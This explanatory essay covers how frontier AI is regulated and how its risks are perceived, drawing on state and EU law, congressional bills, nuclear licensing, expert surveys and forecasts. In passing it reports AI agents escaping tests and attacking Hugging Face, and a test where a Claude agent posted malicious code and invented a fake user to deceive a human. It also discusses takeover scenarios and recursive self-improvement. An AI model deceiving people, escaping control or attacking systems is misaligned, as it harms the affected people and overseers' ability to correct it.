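Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and to protect whistleblowers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's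 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike METR, auditors working under that law will not depend on an invitation.

A $1 million fine is very little to a frontier developer. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and at that rate it takes in $1 million in about 38 minutes. For the smallest company the New York law covers, the fine would equal about 17 hours' revenue.

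Another weakness of California's law is that developers write the frameworks they have to follow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, that Anthropic created a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and places no binding requirements on models it uses only internally. Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. That may be so, but a company can't violate a commitment that its framework leaves out, and the strongest models are often the internal ones.

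The European Union's AI Act goes much further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $14 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $420 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

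The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, summarising a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents, perhaps before the end of the month. The Act may not cover what happened. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission has no power over a dangerous experiment in San Francisco, even though it can keep a finished model off the market in Paris.

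### Bills in Congress

No federal law yet lets the American government block a frontier model for being unsafe. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would change this. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, but they differ in what the government could block:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block models it found dangerous. It would set no binding federal safety standards.
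- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could block a release just by withholding approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government block dangerous models and also limit how fast capabilities grow. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

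MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulation does. But it deals with release, and a model can do harm before it is released, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering harm before release, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, developers might build and replace several generations of models in that time.

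Americans seem to want more outside control than they have. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and asked them to pick one from each pair. They varied the proposals' features at random to measure how much each feature affected the choice. Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Respondents in the United States, China, Britain and Germany also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans.

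### Washington and Beijing

Neither American states nor the European Union can inspect a Chinese AI laboratory, and no international body can inspect laboratories in any country. The main agreement between the two leading countries, the United States and China, is to communicate about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

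The two leaders wrote down very little when they met again in Shenzhen in November, and they left Trump's "joint guardrails" undefined. In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Thorbecke reports. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

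An unwritten promise is hard to enforce because each side can later remember it differently. The incident channel is more useful, because a quick explanation could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons. They did not sign a treaty letting each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites until 1987.

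### How a nuclear plant gets permission to run

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recommends nuclear power as a precedent, on the grounds that the United States set up an independent regulator without waiting for a reactor to melt down. But Congress didn't create the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until 1974, after a military reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961, killing three people, and a reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966. At the time of both accidents, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and policed nuclear power.

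An American AI developer needs no licence to begin a training run. Nuclear licensing is a useful comparison. The owners of Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, applied for a licence in 2008 and could not build the reactor itself until they received it in 2012, after Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had examined the design, the site and the emergency plans.

While building the plant, the owners had to show that it met nearly 400 criteria that the NRC had fixed in advance. The NRC let them load fuel in August 2022, after the plant had met them all. Frontier developers' safety frameworks also include criteria set in advance, but the developers choose those criteria themselves and decide whether they have met them.

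Now that Vogtle 3 is running, NRC inspectors work at the site full-time. Federal rules entitle them to a free office and the same immediate access as a regular plant employee. Anthropic has given METR very similar access. The main difference is that Vogtle's owners cannot make the inspectors leave. The NRC also moves its inspectors to another site after a few years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. Gyges has much the same worry about METR.

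The company running a nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency. The NRC can also shut a plant down. In 1987, it ordered the owner of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, to close both reactors after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed closed for about two years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine plant owners at most a few hundred thousand dollars per violation per day, which is no more of a deterrent than the fines in California's SB 53. Plant owners obey mainly because they can't operate without a licence, and an idle reactor can cost them a million dollars a day. The small size of SB 53's fines would matter much less if California could also suspend a model.

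However, this system would be hard to copy for AI. The NRC can enforce precise limits because engineers understand how reactors fail. The metal tubes that hold the fuel, for example, must stay below 2,200°F if the reactor loses its coolant. As Cotra's argument implies, nobody can yet give a comparable number for misalignment, so an AI licensing agency would have to rely heavily on its officials' judgement. The nuclear process is also slow, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The Vogtle 3 reactor began commercial operation fifteen years after its owners applied for the licence, and together with its twin it cost more than $30 billion.

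### Liability, markets and capture

Opponents of new AI rules can point out that developers must already obey many laws. Fraud, negligence and computer hacking are illegal with or without AI. Existing law can also cost developers far more than the new statutes. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Markets add some pressure too, because business customers avoid unreliable models and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them.

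Some campaigners hope existing law can stop AI development as well as punish it. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, asking a court to block further work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

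But the authors' case was unusually easy to bring, because they could name the books and a statute set damages for each one. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic might never find out which model was used, and the developer's bankruptcy would limit what they could recover. Liability also comes after the harm, while the public's worst fears are about irreversible harm. So existing law probably provides most of the protection needed against ordinary injuries, such as defamation or a faulty product, but very little against catastrophes.

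Another objection to strict rules is that they would help the largest firms, which should concern anyone who fears concentrated control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, such as to keep competitors out. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without capture, compliance costs can favor large firms. If following the rules costs $10 million a year, a company with $14 billion in revenue spends less than 0.1% of it on compliance, a company with $500 million spends 2%, and a start-up may never open.

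The objection that regulation protects incumbents is much stronger against licensing than against the present state laws, which apply in full only to the largest developers. A start-up below New York's $500 million threshold is exempt, so if anything the law favours newcomers. If every large training run required a licence, the newcomers most likely to challenge OpenAI or Google would need one too.

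Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. The Atomic Energy Commission had trouble policing an industry it was supposed to promote. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation may face the same conflict, because it is both the industry's contact in government and its examiner. Companies can try to write the law themselves. In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could have blocked a model under the bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

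Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have displaced so much state law, he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replies that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky. A developer may sincerely want regulation and still prefer the rules it finds easiest to accept, so legislators have good reason to get their advice from people who don't work for it.

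## Does the public misjudge the risk?

Some people who study AI are calmer about it than the public, but others are at least as worried, and on a few questions the public is the least worried group. Specialists' views therefore don't clearly show that the public exaggerates the danger. Where the public and specialists do differ, the gap shows that the public is wrong only if both were answering the same question and the specialists' answer deserves more trust.

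### The Delphi study

The 272 experts who ranked racing among the most severe AI risks also estimated how likely each risk was to end in catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues recruited them from 37 countries, and only nine of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier developer. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three.

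The study covered 24 risks over five years, and the experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did so for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of catastrophe by late 2030 for four of the five most severe risks:

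| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

The study uses "competitive dynamics" to mean an AI race and "power centralisation" to mean that wealth and power gather around those who own or can use powerful AI. The panel expected precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, and from centralised power by about two-fifths. Different starting figures can't explain this difference. Saeri and colleagues note that a higher figure has more room to fall, but centralised power started higher and fell less. One expert called centralised power "perhaps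 the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The difference may also reflect who answered, as 68 experts claimed to know about racing and 80 about centralised power.

In a separate question, all 272 specialists could choose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Few Americans mention corporate power when pollsters ask how they feel about AI, so the specialists may well be more worried than the public about the centralisation of power.

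The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not the chance that a million people will die, because "catastrophe" covers global democratic collapse and more than $100 billion in financial losses as well as more than a million deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, far fewer than a million. Ordinary crime can also cause losses on this scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to $105 billion. However, AI causes only part of this crime, and some experts may have had a single event in mind rather than losses added up over several years.

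The experts partly selected themselves. Some nominated themselves through a public form, and 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Someone who thinks AI risk is overblown has less reason to complete three rounds of rating it. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

An average can also hide wide disagreement. If 60 of the 80 experts on centralised power put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 57%, the average would be 18%, although three-quarters of them had given a much lower figure. The panel did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record. Readers can't safely combine the risks either. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but these risks overlap.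 For example, a rushed model that enabled a cyberattack could count under several headings.

All these figures are therefore subjective probabilities that nobody has been able to check against a long run of similar cases. They are good evidence that many people who study AI risk take racing and centralised power seriously, but not that the chance of catastrophe from centralised power is 18% rather than 5%.

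### Experts who expect AI to do good

Other experts are much more optimistic. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 people who had written or presented work for AI conferences. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
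| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

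Pew's results and the Delphi study can both be right, because Pew asked whether AI's overall effect would be good, while Saeri and colleagues asked how likely the worst outcomes were. A surgeon can expect an operation to succeed and still put the chance of death at 10%. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, about 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

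The two studies also had different participants. Most of Pew's experts had chosen to work on AI, perhaps because they thought it would do good, while the Delphi panel had chosen to work on its risks, so neither group was neutral. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among the male experts, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. AI also progressed rapidly in the year or so between Pew's survey and the Delphi study.

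Some of the gap between the public and Pew's experts may come from the public's mistakes. But a machine-learning engineer who expects AI to raise their pay and a cashier who expects it to take their job could both be right about themselves. About three-quarters of each group expected AI to leave fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 33% of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with 62% of experts. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota driver who imagined driverless trucks on the interstate, was closer to the experts.

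### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants gave forecasts, argued over them in teams and then revised them. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

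These figures are much lower than the Delphi study's, but they are for a far worse event. The tournament also asked about catastrophes short of extinction. A catastrophe had to kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. That is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold. Saeri and colleagues report forecasts ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% for an event of that size by 2030.

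Forecasters also think the danger depends on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and the median expert saw a 2% chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. In the fast one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the median expert put the chance at 10%. Forecasts about political power also depended on the scenario. In the fast one, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

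On one question, the public gave a much lower estimate of risk than experts or superforecasters did. The institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If the forecasters are right, most people underestimate the risk of a serious accident, even though most tell pollsters that AI worries them.

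The public may see less danger partly because it expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Even forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem,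 one of the most famous in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

People who underestimate AI's progress may still judge its danger correctly. Someone could have been wrong about the Olympiad and still be right that people will keep control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk, so we can't yet use a good record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. The results do give some reason to prefer specialists and superforecasters to the public on short-term questions, because educated members of the public would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

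The public's estimates of the risk of very unlikely disasters are also unstable. In research connected with the tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers rephrased the question. Experts may be steadier, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and anchoring (being swayed by a number one has just seen) among the weaknesses of expert surveys too.

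### Christiano's and Hinton's warnings

In November 2026 two leading researchers warned of much greater and more immediate danger. Paul Christiano had helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than he had believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared the problem to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

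Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals run the world much as humans do now. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports him saying that an ordinary person or the American president would have as little hope of stopping them as one person has of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

A week later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

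This estimate is for a takeover, not extinction, so it doesn't directly contradict the superforecasters' 0.38%. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2026 panel's view that, even with fast progress, AI has only a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. One of Christiano's examples is a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public website. When a human got in its way, it created a second, fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. The test shows that an AI system can deceive people to finish a task, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

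About a quarter of Americans think that AI leaders' warnings of extinction are marketing. Marketing is a poor explanation for Christiano's warning, because he also wants developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. But his knowledge of AI doesn't mean he is right, since equally distinguished researchers disagree with him. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks that fears of catastrophe are overstated.

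In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to break down arguments from hundreds of conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. On existential risk, guests disagreed about how quickly AI would improve, what would cause what, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun, for example, expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. Guests rarely disagreed about present facts or about whether extinction would be bad.

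Discussion doesn't easily resolve disputes about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes months of structured discussion among 22 people with opposing views, which brought them little closer together. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Someone who puts it at 3% would seem too worried to the sceptics and not worried enough to the concerned group, so calling that person mistaken means taking a side in a dispute among experts.

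### Dread, unfamiliarity and vivid examples

In the 1970s and 1980s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies, and found that two qualities largely determined how risky a hazard seemed. The first was dread, which people feel most about hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those who bear them. The second was unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a hazard is new and its effects are delayed or hard to observe. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

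Frontier AI is new, hard to understand and outside most people's control, so Slovic's findings predict that people will fear it whatever the true danger is. Some people may also fear AI because they see the world in general as dangerous. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 people from Pew's 2024 survey into four groups by their attitudes to AI, and placed 29% in the most alarmed group. People who were more concerned about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other hazards on local roads as more serious. Seeing the world as dangerous doesn't make them wrong about AI, or about roads, where around 100 Americans die every day.

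The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another source of error in 2002, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a loss of $20 or a painful electric shock. The median answers were:

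| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability rose 99-fold in both cases, but people would pay only 43% more to avoid the shock. If people respond to the risk of extinction as they did to the risk of a shock, those who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 may feel almost as anxious as those who put it at 1 in 10. Their anxiety could then be a fitting response to the danger but out of proportion to its probability.

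People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Americans have watched killer robots in films for decades, and in September 2026 they read about real AI agents that had escaped from tests. Both the films and the escapes make an AI disaster easier to imagine, but only the escapes are evidence that one might happen.

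These habits of mind can also make people too calm. No AI disaster has killed thousands of people, so nobody has one to remember. That may be partly why the public thinks a serious AI accident is less likely than forecasters do. People who pay little attention to probability may also treat a 3% chance as zero.

So the psychology can explain how people might get the risk wrong, but it can't establish whether they have. Showing that dread has inflated a fear requires an independent estimate of the danger. Slovic's researchers could compare people's risk ratings for swimming or driving with records of deaths. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

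### Control, consent and fairness

More information about AI wouldn't necessarily reassure people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that support for AI depends on knowledge, but also on trust in institutions, ethical concerns and how organisations use the technology. People tend to welcome AI that helps doctors make diagnoses and to be warier of AI that replaces human judgement or threatens their rights.

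Slovic thought some of these concerns were legitimate, and wrote in 1987 that there was "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes to risk. People consider control and fairness, among other things, when they dread a hazard. An expert who ranks hazards only by expected deaths has made a moral judgement that nothing else matters, and knowledge of engineering doesn't make that judgement more authoritative.

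The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette developed a similar argument in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). Suppose that 1,000 climbers each accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying on a mountain, and that a chemical company exposes 100,000 townspeople to a 1 in 10,000 chance each, without telling them, and keeps the profits. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. That figure leaves out the fact that the climbers chose their risk and can turn back, while the townspeople neither agreed to theirs nor gained anything from it.

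Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions help people notice such differences. Sympathy can draw attention to the townspeople's position, and indignation to the company's failure to ask them. Emotions can also be mistaken, so Roeser thinks people should examine them critically, as they would any other judgement. If the townspeople learned that the chemical was harmless, they would have no reason to keep fearing it, but they could still resent the company's secrecy.

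Sunstein accepts that governments should respect people's values, but not their factual errors. A single poll answer can reflect both. Suppose that Ana and Ben each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, but Ben is more upset because nobody asked him whether developers should take that chance. He isn't making a mistake about probability, and explaining the statistics wouldn't answer his complaint. But if he raised his estimate to 20% because the situation was unfair, he would be making a factual error.

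Frontier AI is more like the chemical plant than the mountain. A few developers and governments decide how much risk to take, and people who never use AI would still suffer in a catastrophe. The comparison isn't exact, since the townspeople got nothing, whereas many people find AI useful and could benefit from the medical research it speeds up. Nobody could ask everyone on Earth for permission before developing a technology, either. Elected legislatures can give a kind of consent on people's behalf, as they do when they set safety rules for aircraft. But Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would do this for frontier AI, and people in Kenya or Brazil can't vote in American elections.

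Lack of control can also be evidence about the size of the risk. A climber has good reason to be careful on ice because the person who misjudges it is likely to be the one who falls. Moral hazard and competition both weaken an AI developer's reason to be careful, so even someone who knew nothing about neural networks could reasonably expect the developer to take more risk than the public would choose.

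People who understand neural networks also want more control. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more say in how AI is used in their own lives, even though most of the experts expected AI to benefit them.

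## Is the danger of AI exaggerated?

People can reason carefully about AI and still worry too much if what they have heard about it is misleading. Sceptics argue that it is misleading, and their arguments concern the technology itself, the people who warn about it, and the downsides of following their advice.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were never treated as a separate species with its own aims. Their main prediction, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

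Their case rests largely on history. The first factory owners to get electricity tried to replace their steam boilers and change nothing else, which didn't work well. It took about 40 years to learn to rearrange whole factories around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) expects AI to follow a similar pattern. A company can buy a new model in a day, but reorganising its work around the model is slow, and even software companies have hardly started.

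The transcript in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product the engineer understands well enough to answer for. Writing code was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and everything else took as long as before, an engineer would finish in two-thirds of the time and be 1.5 times as productive. Companies that expected to need a tenth as many engineers would still need two-thirds as many for the same amount of work.

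Narayanan's team also found that AI agents have become more capable much faster than they have become reliable. Over about two years, their accuracy rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A business could give the consistent agent the tasks it handles well, but it couldn't trust the erratic one with anything important.

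The employment figures in the keynote are reassuring too. A decade ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to matching them nearly a decade ago. When a task gets cheaper, people often want more of it. These figures are good evidence against mass unemployment next year, but they are less comforting to an individual translator or truck driver, because the total number of jobs can hold steady while particular people lose theirs.

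Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

### Has AI research sped up?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much AI is already speeding up AI research. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

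METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

The finding is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration never happened. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.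 METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. Cotra reasons that training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must explain the acceleration, and they would have to be improving two to three times as fast as they used to. Discovering better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. After also accounting for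 the easiest discoveries coming first, Cotra estimates that labour has increased roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

A tenfold gain would be impossible if AI helped only with writing code. For a gain that large, at most a tenth of the work can stay at the old speed, and in Narayanan's account of software two-thirds of it does. So if Cotra is right, AI research has already stopped following the pattern that makes software reassuring. But the tenfold figure rests on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters more, a smaller gain would be enough. Staff estimates are a weak check on the figure, because people judge their own speed badly. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously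 since then, but people may be no better at estimating their effect.

How far the trend will go is even less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and expects it would probably go very badly. METR was more restrained, writing that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but that Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

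### What slow adoption can and cannot prevent

In September, before METR's report came out, Narayanan explained why faster AI research need not lead to an explosion. Even if AI does every task that somebody can specify, people will still do the parts in between that are hard to write down, and that work will limit the pace. Progress outside the laboratory has other limits. For example, even a treatment invented by someone brilliant often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials.

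One of Narayanan's supporting claims now looks weak. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. Two months later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem. The result fits his broader point that AI does best where answers are easy to verify, because a computer can check a proof, but it is hard to call the result uncreative. Lists of things AI can't do are likely to need frequent revision.

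METR's findings are weaker evidence against the prediction of slow effects, because METR measured how quickly models improve on tests inside one company, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly predicting how quickly offices, hospitals and courts will change. Both can be right, since a hospital's procurement committee would still have to approve a model that is twice as good.

But some of the worst dangers don't depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached the market. Institutions are slow to use AI partly because they need it to be reliable, but attackers don't need reliability. Suppose an agent breaks into only 30% of the systems it tries. No bank would trust software that unreliable to protect its accounts, but a criminal who used it on ten independent targets would have a 97% chance of getting into at least one. If anything, slow institutions are easier to harm,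 because they take longer to patch their software.

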